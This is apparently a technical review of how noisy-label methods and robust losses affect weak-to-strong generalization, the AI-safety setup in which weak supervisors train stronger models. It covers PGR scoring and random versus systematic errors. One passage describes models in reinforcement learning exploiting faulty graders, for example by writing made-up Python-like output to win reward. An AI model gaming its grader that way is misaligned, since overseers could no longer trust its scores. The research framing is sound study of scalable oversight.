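# Noisy-label and debiasing methods in weak-to-strong generalization: what they add to naive training

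## How weak-to-strong training works and how its success is measured

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model trains on labels from a less capable model, some of them wrong, and ends up more accurate than the weaker model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), written at OpenAI, named the effect and introduced the experiment that most later work has copied. Wrong labels are a long-standing problem in machine learning, and many methods exist for training despite them. Whether those methods help here depends on how well plain training does without them and on how the improvement is measured.

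Interest in the effect comes from AI safety. Developers shape language models in large part through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. In OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues give the example of a future system that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably check for safety or for faithfulness to the request. Humans would be "weak supervisors" of such a system. In the experiment, a small language model stands in for the human and a larger one stands in for the future system. Because the experimenters have the correct answers, they can check what the larger model has learned.

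The large model may do more than imitate the small model, because pretraining has already taught it much of what a task requires and the labels may only need to indicate which task is wanted. But it is still trained on the small model's output, and may learn to reproduce that output, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues name two ways their setup may make the problem look easier than it will be. Future models, trained on vast amounts of human writing, may find human mistakes easier to predict than current students find a small model's mistakes. The pretraining text also probably contained human answers to questions much like the test questions, whereas nobody will have written superhuman answers for a future model to learn from.

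### The procedure

For a text-classification task, Burns and colleagues split a correctly labeled dataset in half, keeping examples that share a question or a premise in the same half. They fine-tune a small pretrained model (continue its training on this one task) on the first half. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels the second half. They use separate halves because a supervisor usually does better on examples it was trained on, so its labels for those would be unrealistically accurate. Next, they fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half with these weak labels. They also fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. This copy, the strong ceiling, estimates how well the large model can do with good supervision. They score all three models against correct answers on the same test set. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*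 (2025) still follows these steps.

A weak label can be hard or soft. A hard label is the supervisor's single best guess, 0 or 1 in a yes/no task. A soft label is the probability behind the guess, say 0.7 that an answer is correct. The student's training loss is cross-entropy, which for a yes/no task with weak label *q* and student prediction *p* is

CE = −[*q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)].

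Suppose the student gives probability 0.2 to an answer that the supervisor rated at 0.7. With the soft label, the loss is 1.19 (in natural logarithms) and reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the student also predicts 0.7. If the experimenter rounds the label up to 1, the loss is 1.61 and keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1. The gradient on the student's raw score, before its conversion to a probability, is as large as the gap between prediction and label, which is 0.5 for the soft label and 0.8 for the hard one. Soft labels therefore preserve the supervisor's uncertainty, and an uncertain label changes a student that disagrees with it less than a confident label does. Soft labels don't correct confident mistakes, because with either kind of label the loss is lowest when the student's prediction equals the label, even if the label is wrong. The literature uses "naive training" to mean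 ordinary cross-entropy fine-tuning on all the weak labels, with no allowance for their mistakes.

The student must therefore not imitate its supervisor too closely. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on openly available models, points out that perfect imitation would leave the student no better than its supervisor. One safeguard is early stopping, which ends training before the student has fitted the labels as closely as it could. On the text tasks, Burns and colleagues allow at most two passes through the data and choose the stopping point by accuracy on a held-out validation set. That set also has weak labels, since someone supervising a superhuman model would have no others. This limits the stopping rule, because a student that has begun to copy the supervisor's mistakes still appears to be improving on this test. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong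 Generalization* (2026) reports simulations in which a student with a good starting point quickly drops below its supervisor's error rate, then settles at a level set by the noise in the weak labels.

### The standard testbeds

Burns and colleagues' first testbed consists of 22 natural language processing (NLP) datasets, covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment and other subjects. They convert each dataset into a yes/no task. A multiple-choice question becomes several question-and-answer pairs, each labeled 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. They also balance the classes so that guessing scores 50%. The weak model's labels for these tasks are soft, meaning they are probabilities between 0 and 1. Because each task has only two classes, a wrong hard label must be the opposite of the right one, which makes mistakes easier to model or reverse.

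In the chess puzzle task, the model receives the moves of a game as text and has to write the best next move. The supervisor trains on 50,000 puzzles and labels another 50,000 for the student, with 5,000 more for testing. The labels are hard, meaning that each is the supervisor's most likely move, and training runs for five passes without early stopping. Because a wrong label can be any of many moves, a method that assumes two balanced classes can't be applied directly.

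The third testbed, reward modelling, is the closest to practice. A reward model is the part of RLHF that predicts which of two replies a person would prefer. Burns and colleagues used OpenAI's own comparison data for ChatGPT. They trained for a single pass, with the supervisor's probability for each preference as a soft label. The data are proprietary, so outside groups have had to build substitutes. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent ones, which are yes/no testbeds for chat preferences, checking mathematics and checking code. Each has a second test set that differs from the training data, in source for chat and mathematics and in difficulty for code.

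### Performance gap recovered

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

If a supervisor has 70% accuracy, a naive student has 76% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has closed 6 points of a 20-point gap, so PGR is 0.30. A method that lifts the student to 78% raises PGR to 0.40. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that training on weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones. In an experiment with open models in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), the supervisor scored 68.5%, the student 77.5% and the ceiling was 89.8%, for a PGR of 0.42.

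The smaller the gap, the more a given change in student accuracy changes PGR. If the ceiling in the first example were 74% instead of 90%, the gap would shrink from 20 points to 4, and a method that took a student from 71% to 73% would raise PGR from 0.25 to 0.75. With the original gap, the same improvement raises PGR by only 0.10. Measurement error is magnified in the same way, so a one-point chance error in the student's test accuracy moves PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points and by 0.25 when it is 4.

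PGR can rank two students in the opposite order from accuracy. In a side experiment on image recognition, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two stronger vision models. One student reached 60.7% accuracy against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The other was more accurate, at 64.2%, but it fell further short of its ceiling of 74.9%, so its PGR was only 0.42.

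A gain in PGR needs to be reported with the accuracies because the score can mislead. PGR is negative when the student performs worse than its supervisor, as happened with naive training on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025). But when the supervisor beats the ceiling, the denominator is also negative, so a student worse than its supervisor would get a positive score. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and reports accuracy beside it throughout. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) relies on test accuracy for its main results because it found that differences in PGR between supervisors gave no meaningful insight. That seems too strict for comparing two methods on the same pair of models, where the gap is fixed and PGR only rescales accuracy. The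 complaint is fair for averages over many pairs and datasets, where a few narrow gaps can dominate.

### Recovery over the untrained student

PGR starts counting at the supervisor's accuracy. But the large model may have been better than the supervisor before any fine-tuning, and then PGR credits weak-to-strong training with ability that was there all along. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use a different zero point:

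recovery = (student − untrained student) / (strong ceiling − untrained student).

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already avoided PGR for a similar reason: it studied how much the strong student gained from training, whereas PGR was meant to show the student overtaking its supervisor.

The two scores can differ greatly. The table shows two naive training runs from Uzunoğlu and colleagues, both with models from the open OLMo2 family. The PGR values are calculated from the accuracies.

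| Task and student | Supervisor | Untrained student | Naive student | Ceiling | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, 13 billion parameters | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Chess puzzles, 7 billion parameters | 28.5% | 0.0% | 37.0% | 52.9% | 0.35 | 0.70 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the student would have had a PGR of 0.81 without any training. Fine-tuning on weak labels added less than one point of accuracy, so recovery was 0.12. On chess, recovery is higher than PGR because the untrained model solved no puzzles under the test conditions and every correct move counts as recovered.

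Both scores use the student's shortfall from the ceiling but divide it by different quantities, so converting one into the other requires the accuracies of the supervisor, the untrained student and the ceiling. In the multiple-choice run, one extra point of accuracy raises PGR by about 0.03 and recovery by about 0.14, so a method can look about five times as effective when scored by recovery. That run's PGR of 0.83 is also not comparable with the figures from Burns and colleagues, because its supervisor was an untrained small model, whereas they first fine-tune theirs on correct labels.

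The choice of zero point also matters for the original experiments. On chess, Burns and colleagues found that some students with very weak supervisors were less accurate than the same model without fine-tuning. Such a student can still have a PGR of zero or more if it matches or beats its supervisor, even though training made it worse.

### What naive training achieved

Burns and colleagues measured the original baselines in 2023, using base models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On the NLP tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even when a tiny model supervised a huge one. It rose with the size of both supervisor and student, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size, but for a given supervisor it fell as the student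 grew. Results on reward modelling were disappointing, with PGR usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the models differed only modestly in compute.

On the NLP tasks, using correct labels instead of weak labels to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 0.10, though a real application could not do this. A method that raises PGR by 0.10 over naive training may therefore help no more than stopping at a better time would.

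Smaller open models show the same basic effect. EleutherAI had a model with half a billion parameters supervise one with 8 billion and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, though its default loss was cross-entropy plus a term rewarding confident predictions. On the harder testbeds of 2026, Wen and colleagues reported a PGR of around 0.2 for most of their baselines, which include plain training on weak labels. Two of the researchers then spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat-preference data and reached at most 0.23, while an automated search by AI agents reached 0.97 on the same task.

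Naive training can close half of the gap on one kind of task and a tenth of it on another. This report covers how much more of the gap a method designed for wrong labels can close.

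## Random errors and systematic errors

Two weak supervisors with the same accuracy can produce students of very different quality, because the result also depends on which labels are wrong. A student can average out random errors, but if the errors follow a pattern, it may learn that pattern along with the task.

### Kinds of label noise

The usual way to classify label noise is by what the probability of a mistake depends on. Let *y* be the correct label for an input *x*, *ỹ* the label in the training data and *c* the number of classes. By the definition in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), noise is symmetric if every label has the same probability *τ* of being wrong and all the wrong classes are equally likely:

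P(*ỹ* = *j* | *y* = *i*) = 1 − *τ* if *j* = *i*, and *τ*/(*c* − 1) otherwise.

In a yes/no task, this amounts to flipping each label with the same probability. With class-dependent noise, the probability may differ between classes but not between inputs of the same class. For example, a supervisor might reject 40% of correct answers and accept 10% of incorrect ones, while being no more likely to reject one correct answer than another. A single table of probabilities, the transition matrix, describes such noise completely. Instance-dependent noise needs a separate table for every input:

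*ρ*ᵢⱼ(*x*) = P(*ỹ* = *j* | *y* = *i*, *x*).

When label errors depend on the input, a long question can have a higher error rate than a short one with the same answer. Burns and colleagues classed their weak models' errors as input-dependent and considered them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes two types of instance-dependent noise that learning theorists distinguish in yes/no tasks. Under Massart noise, the error rate varies from input to input but stays below a fixed bound that is less than one half. Under Tsybakov noise, the error rate can be arbitrarily close to one half, but only a small fraction of inputs can have rates that close. In both cases, the correct label is still the more probable one for each input. This may not hold for labels from a trained model because, as Diochnos points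 out, the model may be biased on part of the domain and wrong there more than half the time.

The meaning of "random" varies in this literature. Diochnos classifies instance-dependent noise as "noisy at random" and reserves "noisy not at random" for mistakes that an adversary chooses, whereas an older taxonomy by Frénay and Verleysen classifies instance-dependent noise as "not at random". Here, a random error is one that nobody could predict from the input, and a systematic error is an instance-dependent error regular enough for the student to learn.

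### Two supervisors with 70% accuracy

Two supervisors label inputs for a hypothetical yes/no task in which 30% of the inputs are long and length is unrelated to the answer. One mislabels a random 30% of the inputs. The other labels every short input correctly and every long input incorrectly. Both are 70% accurate.

If the correct answer to 1,000 similar long inputs is yes, the supervisor with random flips labels about 700 of them yes and 300 no. The student minimizes cross-entropy by predicting yes with probability 0.7, so the answer it rates more likely is correct. The other supervisor labels all 1,000 no, so a student that best fits those labels gets every input wrong.

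Diochnos gives a short proof, due originally to Angluin and Laird, that random flips leave the ranking of classifiers unchanged. Suppose a classifier has true error rate *R* and the supervisor flips labels at rate *η*. The classifier contradicts a label either when the label is right and the classifier is wrong, with probability (1 − *η*)*R*, or when the label is wrong and the classifier is right, with probability *η*(1 − *R*). The sum is

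disagreement = *η* + (1 − 2*η*)*R*.

With *η* = 0.3 this is 0.3 + 0.4*R*. A perfect classifier disagrees with 30% of the labels and any other classifier disagrees with more, so the classifier that best fits the noisy labels is also the most accurate. This fails with the supervisor that mislabels long inputs. A classifier that is right on every short input and wrong on every long one agrees with all of that supervisor's labels, so it ranks above a perfect classifier.

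| | Random flips | Every long input wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, all inputs | 70% | 70% |
| Correct labels, long inputs only | 70% | 0% |
| Labels contradicted by a perfect classifier | 30% | 30% |
| Labels contradicted by a classifier that is wrong on every long input | 42% | 0% |
| Accuracy of the classifier that fits the labels best | 100% | 70% |

More data helps when the supervisor's errors are random and hurts when they are systematic. If 30% of labels are flipped at random, a majority vote among 11 similar inputs is wrong about 8% of the time, and a vote among 101 is almost never wrong. Diochnos proves that a number of examples proportional to 1/(1 − 2*η*)² is sufficient. Raising the flip rate *η* from 30% to 45% makes that number 16 times as large, but it stays finite for any rate below 50%. When the errors depend on question length, a student that has seen only a few examples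 may not have noticed the pattern, and may still answer long questions from what it learned in pretraining. More examples make the pattern clearer and lower the student's accuracy.

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, express this contrast as a formula. For a student trained on *n* weak labels and no correct ones, it reduces to

error = *α*/(*λn*)^*β* + *δ* + irreducible error,

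where *α* and *β* describe how quickly the student learns from correct labels and *λ* is the worth of one weak label as a fraction of a correct one. For random flips at a rate of 30%, their estimate of *λ* works out at about 0.12. Such labels are poor value, but the first term still shrinks to nothing as *n* grows. Systematic errors add *δ*, which no quantity of weak labels reduces.

### When a student can ignore the noise

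Given enough data, the general condition for naive training to succeed is that the correct label remains the most probable label for every input. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) call a problem that meets this condition immune to label noise. If every input has one definite correct answer, the condition only requires that, for each input, the supervisor is more likely to choose the correct class than any single wrong class. With ten classes, nearly 90% of the labels can therefore be wrong, provided that the mistakes are spread evenly enough that the correct class remains slightly more likely than each wrong one.

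The condition for immunity is stricter if the task itself is ambiguous. Suppose the correct answer is yes for 60% of inputs of a certain kind, and the supervisor mislabels 40% of these as no but labels every true no correctly. Only 36% of the labels are then yes, so the most probable label has changed from yes to no. Zhu and colleagues prove that immunity holds for every possible task only if, at each input, all classes have the same error rate and the mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong classes, though the rate may vary between inputs.

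This condition is stronger than requiring the labels to be informative. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires only that the two error rates of a yes/no task sum to less than 1 at every input, which ensures that a yes label is more likely when the answer is yes than when it is no. The supervisor in the example meets this requirement, with rates of 0.4 and 0. Its labels contain useful evidence about the answer, but a student that just fits them will still be wrong.

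Zhu and colleagues also measure how far a problem departs from immunity. In a yes/no task, let *p*(*x*) be the true probability of yes and *p̃*(*x*) the probability that the label is yes. The relative signal strength is

*M*(*x*) = max{(*p̃*(*x*) − ½)/(*p*(*x*) − ½), 0}.

It is 0 where the most probable label is wrong. For the supervisor with random flips, it is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 everywhere. For the supervisor that mislabels long inputs, it is 1 on short inputs and 0 on long ones.

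Suppose the signal strength exceeds some value *κ* on all but a fraction *ε* of inputs. A learner that ignores the noise and picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements then has an expected excess error (its error above the lowest achievable) of at most

*ε* + a term of order (1/*κ*)√(*V*/*n*), up to logarithmic factors,

where *n* is the number of examples and *V* measures the complexity of the set of classifiers it chooses from. The theorem assumes that this set contains the best predictor of the noisy labels. Zhu and colleagues then prove that no method using only the noisy labels can guarantee an error much below this. For *K* classes, the lower bound is *ε*(*K* − 1)/*K* plus a term of order (1/*κ*)√(1/*n*). With random flips *ε* is 0, and naive training eventually succeeds. With the length pattern *ε* is 0.3, so naive training may lose 30 points of accuracy, and the lower bound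 for any method is a loss of 15. The factor of two arises because a learner that somehow knew where the labels were worthless could guess at random there and be right half the time.

The result describes the worst case over all problems with the same *ε* and *κ*. A method may still do better on a particular problem, but only by using something beyond the weak labels, such as the student's pretraining, a few correct labels, or a true assumption about how the supervisor goes wrong. Noisy-label methods for weak-to-strong training differ mainly in which of these they use.

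Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, specialised methods often beat noise-ignorant training when an entire neural network learns from noisy labels, because the network overfits. They therefore recommend taking features from a pretrained model and fitting only a simple classifier to the labels. They tested this on CIFAR-N, a pair of image datasets with real human labelling errors. Logistic regression on features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model, reached 95.7% accuracy when 40% of the labels were wrong, against 96.3% for the best specialised method. On the four cleaner sets of labels for the same images, it reached about 98.7% and beat all four specialised methods. On the 100-class dataset, it scored 83.2%, against 73.8% for the best of them. Better features account for part of this lead, since accuracy depended heavily on which model supplied them. The results are encouraging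 for naive training of a strong pretrained student, but less so when all its weights are fine-tuned, as is usual in weak-to-strong work.

### Systematic relative to the student

Taken literally, this theory rules out weak-to-strong generalization. A fixed network that always outputs its most probable label gives the same input the same label every time, so its probability of error on any given input is either 0 or 1. The signal strength is therefore zero wherever the network is wrong, and *ε* equals its whole error rate. Burns and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different argument, which is that with infinite training data, naive fitting should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero.

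Real students train briefly on limited data and can't learn every distinction on which the supervisor's mistakes depend. For example, a supervisor might err whenever a hash function applied to the question's text gives a number below 0.3. The input fully determines each mistake, but no realistic student would discover the rule, so to the student the errors are effectively random. The most-probable-label condition therefore has to hold among inputs that the student treats as alike. Zhu and colleagues apply the condition this way when they estimate that the no-signal region covers at most about 4% of inputs for the CIFAR-N label set in which 40% of labels are wrong. They used linear classifiers on DINOv2 features, and a more flexible learner might find more of the annotators' mistakes predictable.

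Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for students that are linear in the labels, such as a linear classifier on fixed features, trained with squared error. In their main case, the supervisor's error splits into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. The student inherits all of the first part and none of the second:

student's error = lowest error the student could reach with correct labels + representable part of the supervisor's error.

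Li and Cai describe two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and the same spectrum of errors. The student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the largest component of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. Li and Cai also show that no amount of unlabeled data can in general reveal which situation holds, so someone with only weak labels may be unable to tell how harmful the labels' errors are.

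Researchers in reinforcement learning make much the same distinction. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews automatic graders of language-model answers, calls a grading error systematic if a feature of the answer, such as a particular word or layout, triggers it. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but not random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. The same was true of a grader that rejected correct answers in a common format, because the model learned to avoid that format. When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at a mediocre value. When the trigger word was "python", accuracy collapsed to almost zero because the model learned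 to write Python-like code with made-up output. Systematic errors are probably less dangerous in the weak-to-strong setting, because a student with a fixed set of weak labels cannot make errors more frequent by changing its answers, as a model in reinforcement learning can. Even there, the error rate alone is a poor guide to how much harm the errors will do.

### Synthetic errors in weak-to-strong training

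Burns and colleagues tested the idea with artificial supervisors. In one group of tests, they used SciQ, a set of science questions, to train linear probes, which are linear classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The activations came from a mid-sized model in the GPT-4 family, which stayed fixed. The supervisor received only the first *k* features of each activation, while the student received all of them, so the student could reproduce any such supervisor exactly by giving the remaining features zero weight. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and put hard labels on another 13,000.

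With these reproducible errors, students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. They agreed with the supervisors' labels on test questions far more often than the supervisors were right, a sign that they had learned the mistakes. Agreement still fell short of 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the finite data and a light penalty on large weights. The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones and flipped some at random, so that the labels were as accurate as before. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves.

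In a final variant, Burns and colleagues took a supervisor that used 300 features and added various amounts of random noise to its labels. The student reached almost the same accuracy as the original supervisor. As the theory predicts, it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. This suggests that when a real supervisor makes both kinds of error, naive training with enough data already removes the random ones, leaving little for a method designed for random noise to correct.

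Linear probes are a favourable case for imitation, so Burns and colleagues also compared error patterns in full weak-to-strong training. For each dataset, they made several sets of labels with exactly the weak model's error rate. Apart from the weak model's own labels, they started from correct labels and flipped one of the following groups:

- randomly chosen examples
- the longest prompts, by number of characters
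- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was least confident
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was most confidently correct.

PGR varied greatly between these patterns, although the labels were equally accurate. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved for a while and then began to fit its errors. They overfit much sooner when the labels on the longest prompts were flipped. When the flips were random, students often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the signal in the labels without modelling the errors.

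The length patterns resemble the worked example above, and the early overfitting confirms that a student can learn such a rule quickly. The errors of real weak models fall between random noise and these simple rules. They are regular enough for a student to learn eventually but not at once, which is why early stopping helps. It is uncertain how long this advantage will last. Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less than smaller ones, but students gained almost nothing when Burns and colleagues made imitation trivial by writing the weak label into the prompt. They warn that random noise, though easy to overcome, is a poor stand-in for the human errors that future models would learn from.

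Other comparisons at equal accuracy mostly also find that systematic errors harm students more than random ones. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model trained on its own answers to problems with increasingly long numbers did worse than one trained on answers with random errors at a similar rate. Xu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP, a model that matches medical images to text, to label three sets of images. They compared students trained on these labels with students trained on labels flipped at random at the same error rate. The BiomedCLIP students' AUC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.09 to 0.11 lower on tissue slides and 0.08 to 0.20 lower on skin images.

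On chest X-rays with 15 categories, however, students of BiomedCLIP scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher than students trained on randomly flipped labels. BiomedCLIP's labels for individual diseases were often wrong, but Xu and colleagues explain that it could roughly tell normal from abnormal X-rays, which is useful evidence about many diseases at once. Random flips would have destroyed some of that evidence. Systematic errors are therefore not always worse than random ones, at least in tasks with many related classes. Yes/no tasks, which make up most of the weak-to-strong testbeds, leave less room for a wrong label to be partly right.

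### Pretrained language models and random noise

If random errors are easy to handle, a pretrained language model should tolerate many of them without special methods. *Understanding, Combating, and Leveraging Imperfect Data in Natural Language Processing* (Zhu, 2025), a doctoral thesis by a different Zhu, tested this with BERT, a 2018 language model that is very small by current standards. On AG-News, a set of news articles in four categories, randomly replacing 70% of the training labels lowered test accuracy by only about 10%. Even at that noise level, the correct label is still more common than any single wrong one, at 30% against about 23%.

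Accuracy on correctly labeled data rose quickly, then fell as BERT began to memorize the wrong labels. Zhu found that a validation set with equally noisy labels was enough to stop training near the peak. Random errors lower every checkpoint's validation score, but the best checkpoint still tends to score highest.

Errors from labeling rules did more damage. For news headlines in Hausa and Yorùbá, two African languages, the labels came from word lists. One rule, for example, assigned the category "Africa" to texts that named an African country or capital. About half of the Hausa labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels. The comparison with AG-News isn't entirely fair, because the Hausa training set has 2,045 examples and AG-News has 108,000, so errors in the Hausa set have much less chance to average out. But other experiments in the thesis support this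 finding. Language models often fitted the wrong labels from such rules faster than the correct ones, and a noisy validation set no longer reliably showed when to stop training.

Zhu also compared plain BERT with four noise-handling methods: label smoothing, two corrections based on a transition matrix, and co-teaching, in which two networks choose training examples for each other. All the models used early stopping on noisy labels. The best method beat plain BERT by less than 4 percentage points on random noise and by less than 1.5 on rule-based noise. Plain BERT left little room for improvement on random noise, except at very high error rates, but it left a lot on rule-based noise, where the methods had trouble finding the wrong labels. Many such methods treat a high training loss as a sign that a label is wrong. When plain BERT stopped training, its loss separated wrong labels from correct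 ones with an AUC of 0.96 (chance is 0.5) on AG-News with 70% random noise, but only 0.77 on Yorùbá and 0.65 on Hausa, which have rule-based noise.

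## Robust losses

The easiest change to naive training is to replace cross-entropy with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This requires no second model and no estimate of how often the supervisor is wrong. The mathematics is simple and predates weak-to-strong generalization, but its guarantees cover random errors much better than systematic ones.

### Why some losses tolerate random errors

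Suppose a task has *c* classes, and let *L*ⱼ be the student's loss on an input if the label is class *j*. A loss is symmetric if the losses for all possible labels add up to the same constant *C*, whatever the student predicts:

*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*_c = *C*.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that symmetric losses tolerate symmetric noise. Let *y* be the correct class and *η* the probability of a wrong label. The wrong classes are equally likely and together have loss *C* − *L*_y, so the expected loss on the noisy label is

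(1 − *η*)*L*_y + [*η*/(*c* − 1)](*C* − *L*_y) = *ηC*/(*c* − 1) + [1 − *ηc*/(*c* − 1)]*L*_y.

The first term on the right is a constant. The second is the loss on the correct label times a factor that is positive as long as *η* is below (*c* − 1)/*c*, which is 50% in a yes/no task and 90% with ten classes. The classifier with the lowest expected loss on correct labels therefore also has the lowest expected loss on noisy ones. Angluin and Laird's formula for random flips, *η* + (1 − 2*η*)*R*, is the special case for a yes/no task with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Gradient descent can't train a neural network on that loss, because its gradient is zero wherever it is defined.

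Mean absolute error (MAE) does have a slope. It adds up the absolute differences between the student's probabilities and the label. If the student gives probability *p* to the class named by a hard label, then

MAE = 2(1 − *p*).

The student's probabilities sum to 1, so the MAE summed over all *c* possible labels is always 2*c* − 2, which makes the loss symmetric. Cross-entropy, −log *p*, is not symmetric because its sum depends on the prediction. In a yes/no task, the sum is 1.39 if the student gives each answer probability 0.5 and 4.62 if it gives one of them 0.99. If labels are flipped at random with probability *η*, the expected cross-entropy is (1 − 2*η*) times the loss on the correct label plus *η* times this sum, so the noise adds a penalty for confidence.

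With 30% random flips, a student that minimizes cross-entropy gives the correct answer probability 0.7, as in the earlier example. A student that minimizes MAE gives it probability 1, because the expected loss is 1.4 − 0.8*p*, where *p* is the probability the student gives the correct answer. Both students choose the correct answer, so for a flexible student with plenty of data, MAE's advantage under random flips is higher confidence, with no gain in accuracy. Accuracy can differ if the student is too simple to fit every kind of input separately, or if it trains long enough on limited data to memorize individual wrong labels.

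Memorization was a serious problem for the networks that Ghosh and colleagues trained from scratch. On IMDb film reviews, a yes/no sentiment task, cross-entropy and MAE both reached about 88% accuracy with correct labels. With 30% of the labels flipped, cross-entropy fell to 64.7% and MAE to 73.5%.

Ghosh and colleagues also considered error rates that vary with the input, with the mistakes still spread evenly over the wrong classes. A symmetric loss tolerates this noise if the error rate stays below (*c* − 1)/*c* at every input and some classifier has zero loss on correct labels. If the best achievable loss in a yes/no task is *ρ* instead of zero, the classifier that minimizes the loss on noisy labels has a loss of at most *ρ*/(1 − 2*η*_max) on correct labels, where *η*_max is the highest error rate at any input. At an *η*_max of 45%, the bound is ten times *ρ*.

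A supervisor that mislabels every long input violates the condition. Its error rate *η* on those inputs is 1, so the factor 1 − 2*η* is −1, and minimizing the loss on its labels for those inputs maximizes the loss on the correct labels.

### Compromises with cross-entropy

MAE is hard to train with because its derivative is the same size for every example. Cross-entropy has a derivative of size 1/*p*, so a label to which the student gives a low probability *p* has a large effect. This is useful when the labels are correct, because those are the examples the student has yet to learn. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) compared the two losses on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, using correct labels. MAE reached at most 38.3% test accuracy in 2,000 passes through the data, while cross-entropy reached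 39.9% in seven.

Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy lies between the two:

GCE = (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, with 0 < *q* ≤ 1.

Here *q* is a hyperparameter, not the weak label. As *q* approaches 0, the loss becomes cross-entropy, and at *q* = 1 it is 1 − *p*, which is half of MAE. The derivative of the loss with respect to *p* has size *p*^(*q* − 1). Zhang and Sabuncu used *q* = 0.7 in most of their experiments.

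| Probability the student gives to the label | Cross-entropy derivative | GCE derivative, *q* = 0.7 | Half-MAE derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1 |

Robust losses such as generalized cross-entropy and half-MAE discount the labels with which the student disagrees. When the student gives a label a probability of 0.1, the gradient with respect to the student's raw score is 0.90 under cross-entropy, 0.18 under generalized cross-entropy and 0.09 under half-MAE. At a probability of 0.9, all three gradients are between 0.09 and 0.10.

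Zhang and Sabuncu also proposed a truncated version, in which the loss is constant once *p* falls below a threshold, so the student learns nothing from those labels. At their threshold of 0.5, a student on a yes/no task would train only on labels it already agreed with. They avoid discarding labels too early by training on all the data for the first 40 or 80 passes.

Symmetric cross-entropy, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the whole cross-entropy term and adds a robust one:

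SCE = *a*·CE + *b*·RCE.

Reverse cross-entropy (RCE) exchanges the roles of student and label, giving −Σ *p*ⱼ log *w*ⱼ, where *p*ⱼ is the student's probability for class *j* and *w*ⱼ is the label's. A hard label gives every other class probability 0, whose logarithm is −∞, so in practice a finite value −*A* replaces the logarithm. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) points out that RCE is then *A*(1 − *p*), a multiple of MAE. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *A* = 4, the derivative is 14 at a probability of 0.1 and 5.1 at 0.9. Unlikely labels still have more effect than likely ones, but less than three times as much, compared with nine times for cross-entropy.

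Researchers are still looking for losses that tolerate noise and also train well. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) proposes a broader family that includes symmetric losses as a special case, since symmetric losses usually underfit. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) gives the same trade-off as the motivation for its own designs. Lemire Paquin and colleagues show that any loss becomes symmetric if one subtracts its average over all possible labels:

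symmetric part of *L*_y = *L*_y − (*L*₁ + … + *L*_c)/*c*.

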